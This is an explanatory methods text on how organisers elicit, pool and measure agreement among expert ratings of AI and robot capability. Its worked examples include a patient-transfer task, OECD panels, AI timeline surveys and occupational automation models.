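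Organisers can tell why experts changed their answers only if they keep the first answers and ask about every change. A short list of reasons would be enough: the expert learned of a machine or a test result, misread the task, made a slip, or became less sure because others disagreed. Experts who choose the first reason should name the machine or result so that the organisers can check it and pass it on.

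An expert can reasonably become less sure if 11 well-informed colleagues think a robot would fail. But the average of the first answers already includes those 11 opinions, so if the twelfth expert adopts them too, the organisers count the same evidence twice. When an expert changes an answer because others disagree, the organisers should use the first answer to calculate the group's result.

The pattern of movement offers a further clue. Suppose everyone moves the same fraction *k* of the way towards the group average:

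new answer = old answer + *k* × (average − old answer)

If every expert moves a fraction *k* of the way to the group's average, the average stays the same and the standard deviation shrinks to (1 − *k*) times its former size. If the 12 experts all moved halfway, their average would remain 27% while the standard deviation fell from about 26 points to 13. They would appear to agree much more without having learned anything new about robots. If they instead saw a convincing film of a robot moving patients, even those already at the average should raise their ratings. Clearing up a misreading can also leave the average unchanged, so organisers still need to know why experts changed their ratings.

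People who leave between rounds can create the same false impression. If the two experts at 75% drop out, the average falls to 17.5% and the spread narrows, though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should therefore measure changes in opinion only among people who answered in both rounds, and compare the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

Experts may not notice, or may not want to admit, that they followed the crowd. With a panel as large as that of Saeri and colleagues, organisers could test for this by random assignment. After the first round, a third of the members would see only other members' ratings, a third would see only the reasons for those ratings, and the rest would see neither. Everyone would then answer again. If those who saw only ratings moved towards the average more than those who saw nothing, the difference would measure the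 effect of seeing ratings alone. To find out whether discussion made the answers more accurate, the organisers would need questions whose answers they could later check, such as the PISA items that the OECD afterwards gave to GPT-3.5.

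## How many judgements are combined into one?

Once the experts have given their final answers, a health ministry will probably want a single figure for the patient transfer. The organisers have to choose a formula to combine the answers, and the choice can change the result a lot. If three experts put the chance that an existing machine can do the task at 1%, 20% and 60%, the group's answer could be 27%, 20%, 13.5% or about 6%, depending on the formula.

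### Five formulas

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, *n*:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The mean of the three experts' answers is (1% + 20% + 60%) ÷ 3 = 27%. Using the mean assumes that every expert's answer deserves equal weight and that their errors tend to cancel out. If the third expert said 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise by ten percentage points, but if the first said 0.1% instead of 1%, it would fall by only 0.3 points.

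The median here is 20%. With an even number of experts, it is halfway between the two middle answers. Using the median assumes that the order of the answers matters but the distance between them does not, so the third expert could answer 99% without changing the result. This is useful if that expert misread the question, but it is a drawback if they are the only one who has seen the robot.

An opinion pool is a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. The linear opinion pool multiplies each answer by a weight, *w*, and adds the results:

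pool = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights in a linear pool add up to 1, so the mean is a linear pool in which each of the *n* experts has a weight of 1/*n*. If the first expert gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the result is 20.5%. Weighting the experts this way assumes that the organisers can justify the weights.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the organisers first convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The three answers become odds of 1/99, 1/4 and 3/2. The organisers then multiply these together (1/264), take the cube root because there are three experts (0.156), and convert the result back into a probability, 0.156 ÷ 1.156 = 13.5%.

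The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers much more weight than the mean does. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the answers 1% and 10% with the answers 0.1% and 10%. The mean is about 5% for both pairs, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Using the geometric mean of odds therefore means assuming that experts who give extreme answers have good reasons for them and are not simply overconfident.

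Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power, *a*, greater than 1:

new odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

Raising the combined odds to a power *a* assumes that the experts know different things, so that each is more cautious than someone with all their information would be. Suppose three experts all start at 50%, each sees a different successful trial of a lifting robot, and each moves to 70%. The mean is 70%, but someone who had seen all three trials would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 12.7, and reach 93%. Setting *a* to 3 gives the same result. If the experts had all seen the same trial, 70% would be right and the mean would need no adjustment. The correct power depends on how much the experts' sources overlap, which organisers seldom know.

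The table applies the formulas to the original answers, and then to the same answers with 0% in place of 1%.

| Method | 1%, 20%, 60% | 0%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 26.7% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Linear pool with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ | 20.5% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.5% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with *a* = 1.5 | 5.8% | 0% |

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, even if a thousand other experts say 99%, because 0% has odds of zero and the mean multiplies all the odds together. If one expert answers 0% and another answers 100%, the mean is undefined.

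Organisers can avoid this by replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, a step called winsorising, but the result then depends on the limit they choose. Replacing 0% with 0.1% gives the three experts a pooled answer of 6.7%, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 3.2%. Adamczewski tried various limits on the 2023 survey of AI authors. The geometric mean of odds was close to the ordinary mean only when he treated every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. He thinks such a limit is too severe, since the survey asked people about chances of 10% and 90%.

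The OECD's confidence scale has five steps, including 0% and 100%, so an expert who thinks the chance is 5% has to choose between 0% and 25%. Because a 0% often means only "very unlikely", the mean and the median suit the scale better than methods based on odds.

### Two panels with the same average

Two invented panels of 12 experts rate the patient transfer on the OECD's scale.

| Answer | Panel A | Panel B |
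|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 experts | – |
| 25% | 3 experts | 2 experts |
| 50% | – | 8 experts |
| 75% | 3 experts | 2 experts |
| 100% | 3 experts | – |
| Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |

Half of Panel A's members think a machine probably or certainly can't move the patient, the other half think it probably or certainly can, and nobody answered 50%, which is both the mean and the median. Panel B is mostly unsure. A ministry that sees only "50%" can't tell the two panels apart, although it should respond to them differently. With Panel A, it should ask the six optimists which machine they have in mind. With Panel B, more discussion among the same people may not help much, so the ministry would do better to look for experts who have worked on lifting robots or pay for a trial.

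The median can also change sharply when one member of a divided panel changes their answer. If one member of Panel A moves from 25% to 75%, the median jumps from 50% to 75%, while the mean rises only to 54%. The same change in Panel B leaves the median at 50%. More elaborate formulas don't solve the problem. The geometric mean of odds is undefined for Panel A. For Panel B it is 50%, and extremising can't change that because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. With only 12 experts, the organisers can publish the number who gave each answer, alongside a measure of spread.

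### Weights based on test questions

Equal weights give someone who has built a lifting robot the same say as someone who has only read about one. The classical model, which Roger Cooke described in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. As in the IDEA protocol, these are questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will.

For each question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall into the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The table shows how two invented experts do on ten questions.

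| | Lowest band | Second band | Third band | Highest band | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true values | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Expert 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For each band, *s* is the share of true values that fell into it and *q* is the expected share. The organisers add up *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *q*) over the four bands, multiply by twice the number of questions, and look up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. Expert 2 was overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have.

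An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the organisers add up *q* × ln(*q* ÷ *r*) across the bands, where *r* is the share of all plausible values that lies in the band. Suppose the question is how many times in 100 a robot will succeed. An expert whose three numbers are 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76, while one who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because that answer implies that every result is equally likely. The organisers then average the scores over all questions.

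An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if calibration falls below a chosen cut-off. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, so they usually affect the weights more than informativeness scores do. Even if Expert 2's ranges are twice as informative, Expert 1 gets more than 99% of the weight for being better calibrated. If Expert 1 gives a machine a 20% chance of succeeding in at least half its attempts and Expert 2 gives it 60%, the weighted answer is about 20%, compared with 40% under equal weights.

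Cooke and colleagues have re-analysed many past studies, on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes, and found that performance weights usually beat equal ones. The comparison is fair only if they test the weights on new questions, since weights will look good on the questions used to set them. Baret and colleagues accept that performance weights allow for differences in expertise, but warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that testing experts may alienate them. Two members of that team, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are worth using.

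With few test questions, luck strongly affects experts' scores. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 70% of the time. On ten questions, the worse expert will score at least as well as the better one about 19% of the time. More questions would reduce the error, but the OECD already had trouble getting computer scientists to finish its surveys.

For AI and robot tasks, the most useful test questions would be about trials with unpublished results. A laboratory could have a robot lift weighted dummies 100 times, and the experts could estimate the number of successes before seeing the result. For the conversation with the patient, they could predict how a named language model will score on a new set of questions. Forecasts that can be checked within a few weeks would also work. Published benchmark results are easier to find, but questions about them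 partly test whether the expert remembers the paper.

The test questions also have to resemble the task. Someone who is good at predicting language models may know little about lifting, so the organisers might need separate weights for the two parts of the job, and would have to renew them as the technology changes. But the more closely the questions resemble the patient transfer itself, the closer the organisers come to measuring it directly, and the less they need the experts' opinions. For a panel of 12, equal weights and a published list of each expert's reasons seem a better use of everyone's time, unless good test questions already exist.

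### From three answers to a curve

In the 2023 survey of published AI researchers, half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so their raw answers can't be averaged together. Grace and colleagues therefore turned each person's answers into a curve showing the chance that the event will have happened by any given year.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The curve's shape depends on two numbers, which the team chose to minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. The team then took the mean of everyone's curves at each year, which is a linear opinion pool with equal weights.

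The team averages probabilities, so a person who says "never" adds 0% in every year that matters. Averaging the years directly would not have worked, because some people wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team recorded as 100,000,000 years. Adamczewski reports that among those asked for the number of years until an even chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. The team also removed 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for an event that stays true once it has happened. When someone wrote "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10.

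Adamczewski objects that a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Respondents never saw their curves, so they couldn't correct them. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the group's result barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones made little difference among so many.

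Replacing the mean of the curves with the median made a larger difference. The table gives the years from Adamczewski's comparison in which the group's probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The figure of 2110 for occupations is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

| Question and formula | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
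| Every occupation, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

If a fifth of respondents think the event will practically never happen, the mean probability can't rise above 80%, however certain everyone else is, whereas the median passes 80% as soon as half the respondents do. The year 2843 therefore does not mean that a typical researcher expects to wait eight centuries. In the early years, by contrast, a few people who expect rapid progress raise the mean well above the median.

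The respondents' answers about the automation of every occupation resemble Panel A. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. Almost nobody gave a probability near the average of about 50%. The shaded band around the published curve shows how precisely the survey estimated the average, so it does not reveal this split either. A band that covered 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

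Adamczewski is unsure whether the median is an improvement, and chose it partly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Adamczewski defends pooling the questions about tasks and occupations by arguing that readers will remember only one number anyway. Of seven articles that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks. But respondents may have understood the two questions as being about different events, in which case the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either. Publishing the pooled curve alongside the two separate ones would address both concerns.

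### From 70 occupations to 702

Experts can't rate every job in an economy, so some researchers have them rate a few and use a statistical model to predict the rest. The best-known example is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the job descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data. They gave each occupation a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, and chose only occupations they felt confident about. They then took nine ratings for every occupation from O\*NET, an American government database of what jobs require. The nine ratings cover things they thought were hard for machines: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation,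 persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Their model, a Gaussian process classifier, gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. It converts each score, *f*, into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones ends up near 50%. Frey and Osborne used the model to calculate a probability for all 702 occupations, and counted everyone in an occupation at 70% or above as at high risk. A threshold like this discards information. If two occupations employ a million people each, and their probabilities are 71% and 69%, the method counts everyone in the first as at high risk and no one in the second.

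The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, using 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model scored the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct. The test probably also overstates the model's accuracy, because the 70 labelled occupations were those the researchers had found easiest to judge.

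Errors spread because each label affects the predictions for every similar occupation, and there are about ten occupations for each label. Frey and Osborne treated their labels as imperfect, and the model can partly correct an isolated mistake if similar occupations have the opposite label. It can't correct a mistake that the labellers made repeatedly. For example, if they underestimated how hard it is to gather information, they would have wrongly labelled many office jobs as automatable, and the model would have learned to do the same. The accuracy test would not have revealed this, because the labels used for checking would have contained the same mistake.

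Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, suspect that something like this happened. The experts had to assume that plenty of data was available when they labelled the jobs, yet collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. They labelled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, including accountants and auditors, who interview staff and interpret a company's results. Coelli and Borland also point out that Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions into a single 1 or 0. A job that divided the experts evenly, as the patient transfer divided Panel A, may therefore look the same in the data as one on which everyone agreed.

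Coelli and Borland list studies that applied the American probabilities based on these labels to Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and 40 developing countries, among others. They also found that, after accounting for how routine each job was, the probabilities did not improve predictions of how employment in American occupations changed from 2013 to 2018. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* is more favourable to prediction methods in general, and reports that changes in hiring and wages have partly confirmed several of them.

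### Strict and lenient raters

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, addressed some of these problems by asking more people about individual tasks. They surveyed 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI, who gave 4,599 ratings. Each expert rated the five most important tasks in each of five occupations from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today), or chose "Unsure". The survey covered 70 occupations, so each task received about 13 ratings.

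When experts rate different tasks, differences in strictness can distort the results. A simple way to allow for this is to treat each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = task's score + rater's leniency + random error

Ratings can be adjusted for how lenient each expert is, but only if the experts have rated some of the same tasks. Suppose a lenient expert rates two tasks 3 and 4, and a strict expert rates the same tasks 2 and 3. The lenient expert then rates a third task 3, and the strict expert rates a fourth task 3. The lenient expert's ratings of the shared tasks are one point higher, so subtracting half a point from that expert's ratings and adding half a point to the strict expert's gives the third task 2.5 and the fourth 3.5.

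Duckworth and colleagues used a more flexible method called Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination. In its general form, it estimates how often each rater gives each answer for every possible true score. If a rater often says 3 when the true score seems to be 2, the method treats a 3 from that rater as partial evidence for a 2. It can therefore allow for leniency without a separate leniency term, and Duckworth and colleagues don't describe one. They say their weights reflect each expert's tendency to agree with the others.

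These weights resemble Cooke's, but are based on agreement instead of known answers. An expert who disagrees with everyone may lose influence, whether the cause is carelessness or better information. Neither method can detect leniency that all the raters share, because if every expert rates machines half a point too highly, no one stands out as lenient.

To extend the ratings, the team grouped about 20,000 tasks into 2,067 work activities, such as "cut fabrics" or "prescribe medications". They described each activity with ratings of the skills, knowledge and abilities it requires, and trained a Gaussian process model on the activities the experts had covered. O\*NET gives those ratings for whole occupations, so every task in an occupation starts with the same ratings. For a nurse, lifting a patient and updating a chart would have identical ratings until the model averaged each with similar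 tasks in other jobs.

The model's prediction was within half a point of the experts' combined score for 64.5% of activities. Guessing the average score every time would have come that close for 57.5%, so using the description of the work added only seven percentage points. Where the prediction differed from the experts' score, it was often unclear which was right. Experts gave "connect electrical components or equipment" a 1, while the model predicted 2.69. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes be correcting unreasonable ratings. But it also predicted low scores for processing customers' bills and backing up data, which computers were already doing. Activities like these would make good test questions for both models and experts.

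A few labels can affect the scores of several activities that no expert rated. In their list of the 25 highest-scoring unrated activities, at least eight involve fabric or clothing, including sewing, cutting and repairing it. Those scores are probably high because the 70 rated occupations included sewing machine operators and textile pressers. If the experts overestimated what machines could do in those two jobs, the model would have scored all eight activities too high.

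The choice of raters also affects the predictions. Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019), in *Towards better healthcare*, trained the same kind of model on 2,608 ratings from 150 healthcare workers and compared it with the model based on technical experts. Across 191 healthcare activities, the average score was 2.26 with the healthcare workers' ratings and 2.54 with the technical experts'. For operating on patients, the scores were 2.1 ("mostly not automatable") and 3.05 ("mostly automatable"). The 70 occupations that the technical experts rated did not include surgeon or nurse, so their score for surgery came from ratings of other work. The comparison is not exact, because the healthcare workers rated activities directly and the technical experts rated narrower tasks. A ministry that used either model for the patient transfer would be relying on guesses, because the technical experts' model infers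 scores for nursing from other jobs and the healthcare workers were guessing what machines can do.

### Averaging the models

Some researchers now combine whole models, as others combine experts' judgements. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six published models of how exposed each occupation is to AI, including Frey and Osborne's, and found that they differed markedly. In the models published since 2020, better-paid occupations are generally more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne found that they had a lower risk of automation. To give students and career advisers a clearer answer, Steele and Cruz averaged five models, including their own. On this average, healthcare practice offers the best combination of higher pay and lower exposure.

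Averaging should reduce errors specific to one model, but the models measure different things. One counts matches between job tasks and AI patents, another uses ratings of what language models could do, and the newest ones use records of what people ask chatbots to do. Their average doesn't measure anything specific, such as the share of a nurse's tasks that a machine can perform. Mistakes in one model can also carry over into another. Steele and Cruz examined a model from the AI company Anthropic that gives a task zero exposure if an earlier model rated it as mostly infeasible for a language model. If the earlier rating is wrong, an average that includes both models counts the mistake twice.

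## How is agreement among experts measured?

An average doesn't show whether the experts agreed, so organisers usually report a measure of agreement too. They can choose from many measures, and the same answers can count as consensus on one and disagreement on another. Some measures describe the answers about a single task, such as transferring a patient. Others need a set of tasks, because they compare how experts rate one task with how they rate the rest.

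### Agreement on a single task

In an invented example, three experts in Panel A answer 0%, three answer 25%, three answer 75% and three answer 100%. In Panel B, eight answer 50%, two answer 25% and two answer 75%. The average answer in both panels is 50%.

The simplest measure is a majority threshold. The organisers choose a share, such as more than half or two thirds, and check whether that many experts gave the same answer. If the answers are on a scale, the organisers first have to decide which ones to group together. Kalamova counts 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes", so "Maybe" (50%) is in neither group. With this grouping, Panel A splits six to six and Panel B splits two to two, so neither has a majority, even though two thirds of Panel B answered "Maybe".

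The interquartile range is the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the answers. For Panel A, that interval runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, so the interquartile range is 75 percentage points (other conventions for small groups give slightly different figures). For Panel B it is zero, because everyone in the middle half said 50%. The measure leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, so it would still be zero for Panel B if the other four members had answered 0% and 100%.

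The standard deviation uses every answer. The organisers square each answer's distance from the mean, average the squares and take the square root:

- Panel A: √((6 × 50² + 6 × 25²) ÷ 12) = 39.5 points
- Panel B: √((4 × 25²) ÷ 12) = 14.4 points

The highest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0% to 100% is 50, when half the experts answer 0% and half answer 100%. Baret and colleagues report that the OECD also used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It works well for quantities such as prices but badly for this scale. Suppose experts are asked whether a machine would succeed, and their answers average 10% with a standard deviation of 15. The coefficient is 1.5. If the same experts were asked whether the machine would fail, their answers would average 90% and the coefficient would be 0.17, even though their opinions were the same.

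In 2007 William Tastle and Mark Wierman proposed a measure designed for ordered scales. Stan, a statistical software project, gives the formula for "dissention", and consensus is one minus that:

consensus = 1 + Σ *p* × log₂(1 − |*x* − mean| ÷ width of the scale)

Here *p* is the share of experts who chose the answer *x*, and Σ is the sum over all the answers. An answer at the mean leaves the score unchanged, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. An answer a quarter of the scale away from the mean lowers the score by 0.415 times its share, and an answer half the scale away lowers it by its whole share.

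- Panel A: 1 − (½ × 0.415) − (½ × 1) = 0.29
- Panel B: 1 − (⅓ × 0.415) = 0.86

A score of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means an even split between the two extremes, according to Ruedin's *consensus {agrmt}*, a guide to software that calculates the score. Scores in between are less intuitive. For example, experts spread evenly over all five steps would score 0.43. Organisers also have to use the width of the whole scale in the calculation. If they used only the range of the recorded answers, which is 50 points in Panel B, that panel's score would fall to 0.67.

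Panel B scores high because its members agree that they don't know. None of these measures of spread shows which answer the experts agree on, so a ministry also needs the average.

### When do seven of 12 make a consensus?

In the OECD's July 2022 study, Kalamova treats seven or more of the 12 experts on the same side as "full consensus". By this rule, the experts reached consensus on nine of the 13 tasks. They thought AI could do four of them and could not yet fully do the other five. The four disputed tasks were the manicure and one task each from product design, metalworking and office work. The patient transfer is not one of these, and most experts thought AI wasn't ready for it, so it must be among the five tasks they thought AI could not yet fully do.

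Agreement among seven of 12 experts can easily arise by chance. If 12 people each chose yes or no by tossing a coin, at least seven would give the same answer about 77% of the time, because only 924 of the 4,096 possible outcomes are six-six splits. Across 13 tasks, coin tosses would produce a consensus on about ten, one more than the OECD found.

This comparison is too harsh, because the experts could also answer "Maybe" or "Don't know", and neither counts towards a side. The last column of the table is instead based on each expert picking one of the five percentages at random.

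| Experts on the same side | Chance with coin tosses | Chance with random answers on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 77% | 32% |
| 8 or more | 39% | 11% |
| 9 or more | 15% | 3% |
| 10 or more | 4% | 0.6% |

Random answers on the five-step scale would produce about four consensuses in 13 tasks, well short of nine. If the experts rarely chose "Maybe", coin flips are a fairer comparison than random answers on this scale.

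The actual majorities may also have been larger than seven, which the published averages can partly check. The lowest average for any task was 10%. If all 12 experts gave a rating, their answers must have added up to 125 points, or five steps of 25. Each expert who didn't lean towards "no" accounts for at least two of those steps, so there were at most two of them, and at least ten experts leaned towards "no". By the same reasoning, at least ten leaned towards "yes" on the task that averaged 92%, and at least eight towards "no" on chemical waving, which averaged 19%. Agreement on these three tasks was stronger than the rule required. For the other six, readers should check the number of experts on each side in Kalamova's chart before relying on the word "consensus".

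Calling this a consensus overstates the agreement, because seven of 12 is 58%, which is not a large majority even of the panel. Baret and colleagues, in the same OECD volume, conclude that the ratings varied considerably and that none of the project's studies reached an overall consensus.

### A stricter rule

Saeri and colleagues used a much stricter definition of consensus in their Delphi study. Experts rated vulnerability to each risk and responsibility for it from 1 to 5. The team counted them as agreeing on an item only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

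For a panel of 12 on a five-step scale, the Delphi rule requires at least 11 people to be within one step of the median, including at least eight on it. Random answers would pass less than 0.3% of the time, and a panel split seven to five between "yes" and "no" would fail. Panel A also fails. Panel B passes because all 12 members are within one step of its median of 50%, and eight are on it. The OECD's rule gives the opposite result for Panel B because it tests whether experts lean towards one side. The Delphi rule tests whether they gave nearly the same answer, even if that answer is "Maybe".

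Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a median of 5 means at least half the experts answered 5, which is already close to the 60% needed for consensus. A median of 3 doesn't require many experts to give the same answer, since half could answer above 3 and half below. The size of this effect is uncertain because the team mentions only the 90% condition when reporting its results.

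The team did not apply the rule to the severity of harm because experts had given a probability for each level, and a threshold would have hidden each expert's uncertainty.

### Agreement across a set of tasks

When the same experts rate many tasks, organisers can ask whether they agree more than their general habits would produce. An expert who says "no" to everything will often match another who does the same, even if neither has thought about the tasks. Fleiss' kappa allows for this:

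kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two experts picked at random gave the same answer to the same task. Expected agreement is the chance that two answers picked at random from all the tasks combined are the same. Kappa, which compares the two, is 1 when the experts always agree and about zero when they agree no more often than expected.

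Kappa can't measure agreement on a single task, because there are no other tasks to compare it with. With 12 experts, kappa is always −0.09 unless they are unanimous, so Panels A and B get the same score. The basic form of kappa also ignores how far apart answers are, so it counts 0% and 25% as the same amount of disagreement as 0% and 100%.

Krippendorff's alpha takes distance into account, and it can handle tasks with different numbers of raters. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. If the organisers treat the ratings as equally spaced numbers, this becomes:

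alpha = 1 − (average variance of the ratings within a task ÷ variance of all the ratings)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, calculated here by dividing the sum of squared deviations from the mean by one less than the number of ratings. An alpha of 1 means that, for each task, all the experts gave the same rating. An alpha of 0 means that ratings of the same task differ as much as ratings of different tasks. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended a value of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

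Kendall's *W* uses only the order in which each expert ranks the tasks:

*W* = 12*S* ÷ (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

Kendall's *W* measures how closely *m* experts agree when they rank *n* tasks. It is calculated from *S*. To find *S*, the organisers add up the ranks each task received, subtract the average total from each task's total, square the differences and add them together. *W* is 1 if all the experts rank the tasks in the same order, and 0 if their rankings show no overall agreement.

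The three measures can give very different results for the same ratings. Suppose a strict expert rates three tasks at 0%, 25% and 50%, and a lenient one rates them at 50%, 75% and 100%. Both rank the tasks in the same order, so the rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, *S* is 8, and *W* is 12 × 8 ÷ (4 × 24) = 1. Alpha is zero, because the variance is 1,250 both within each task and across all six ratings. Kappa is −0.29, because the experts never gave the same answer to a task. A ministry could rely on their shared ranking to decide which task to test first, but it could not use their ratings to settle whether a machine can do the first task, which one expert rates at 0% and the other at 50%.

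In the OECD's occupational study, some experts were much more lenient than others. Kendall's *W* would show whether the strictest and most lenient experts still agreed about which tasks were harder.

| Measure | Question it answers | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (Kalamova's rule) | Do at least seven of 12 lean the same way? | No | No |
| Rule of Saeri and colleagues | Did nearly everyone give about the same answer? | No | Yes |
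| Interquartile range | How wide is the middle half of the answers? | 75 points | 0 points |
| Standard deviation | How far are answers typically from the mean? | 39.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Tastle and Wierman | Where is the panel between an even split at the extremes (0) and unanimity (1)? | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Do experts match on each task more often than their overall mix of answers predicts? | Needs several tasks | Needs several tasks |
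| Krippendorff's alpha | Are ratings of the same task closer together than ratings in general? | Needs several tasks | Needs several tasks |
| Kendall's *W* | Do experts rank the tasks in the same order? | Needs several tasks | Needs several tasks |

### Why kappa can be low when nearly everyone agrees

Suppose 12 experts answer yes or no for ten tasks, and on each task 11 say "no" and one says "yes". Two experts picked at random give the same answer to a task 83% of the time. But 92% of all the answers are "no", so two answers picked at random from the whole set match 85% of the time. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.847) ÷ (1 − 0.847), or −0.09, which looks like no agreement.

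Now suppose that on five of the ten tasks the 11 say "yes" and the one says "no". The experts match as often as before, but half of all the answers are now "yes" and half "no", so expected agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.67.

Kappa therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the experts. If machines fail at almost every task on the list, experts have few chances to show that they can tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, and a few differing answers can reduce kappa to zero. Organisers can avoid misleading readers by publishing the percentage of matching answers alongside kappa.

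Baret and colleagues report that kappa generally indicated low agreement in the OECD's studies, but that the project could establish a global consensus in most cases once it considered written reasons and discussions. The lopsided mix of "yes" and "no" answers probably explains only a little of the difference between these findings. In the 2021 literacy study, the average majority was 78% of those who gave a definite answer, and the majority thought AI could answer 80% of the questions. If every question had exactly that majority, kappa would be about 0.15. If the majorities were the same size but evenly divided between "yes" and "no", kappa would still be only about 0.25. For numeracy, where the average majority was 62%, the same rough calculation gives a kappa of about zero, almost entirely because the experts were split on the questions.

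The ratings and the discussions also dealt with different things. In the 2016 discussion, the experts agreed that AI systems had trouble with questions that combine several kinds of material, such as text and pictures, and that developers tend to tune systems too closely to one set of questions. Two people can accept both statements and still disagree on a particular question, with one rating it at 25% and the other at 75%. General statements are easier to agree on than numbers. The OECD also had no numerical measure of agreement in the meetings to compare with kappa.

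Baret and colleagues suggest that gaps in knowledge, as well as unclear instructions, kept the experts' ratings from agreeing. For example, a language specialist who has missed recent progress in computer vision may underestimate how well AI can answer a question with pictures.

### The Stanford ratings

Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University published alpha for a large set of capability judgements in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They asked 52 AI experts to rate tasks from the O\*NET database. The study covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations, so it excluded physical work such as the patient transfer. The experts used five-point scales to rate how far current AI systems could automate each task and how much human involvement it still needed, from none to continuous.

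Alpha was 0.539 for automation capability and 0.511 for human involvement. Both are below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommended for tentative conclusions, so readers should be cautious about a single task's score. An average over many tasks is more reliable, provided the experts' errors aren't all in the same direction. The experts also had similar backgrounds. The team recruited them by word of mouth, 25 of the 52 were doctoral students, and 14 of the students and postdoctoral researchers were at Stanford.

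Even these figures may be too high. At least two experts rated each task independently, and the team added reviews to ensure that the standard deviation of each task's ratings was no more than 1. Suppose two experts rate a task 2 and 5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1. If four more experts then rate it 4, the standard deviation falls to 0.98, even though the first two experts still disagree as much as before.

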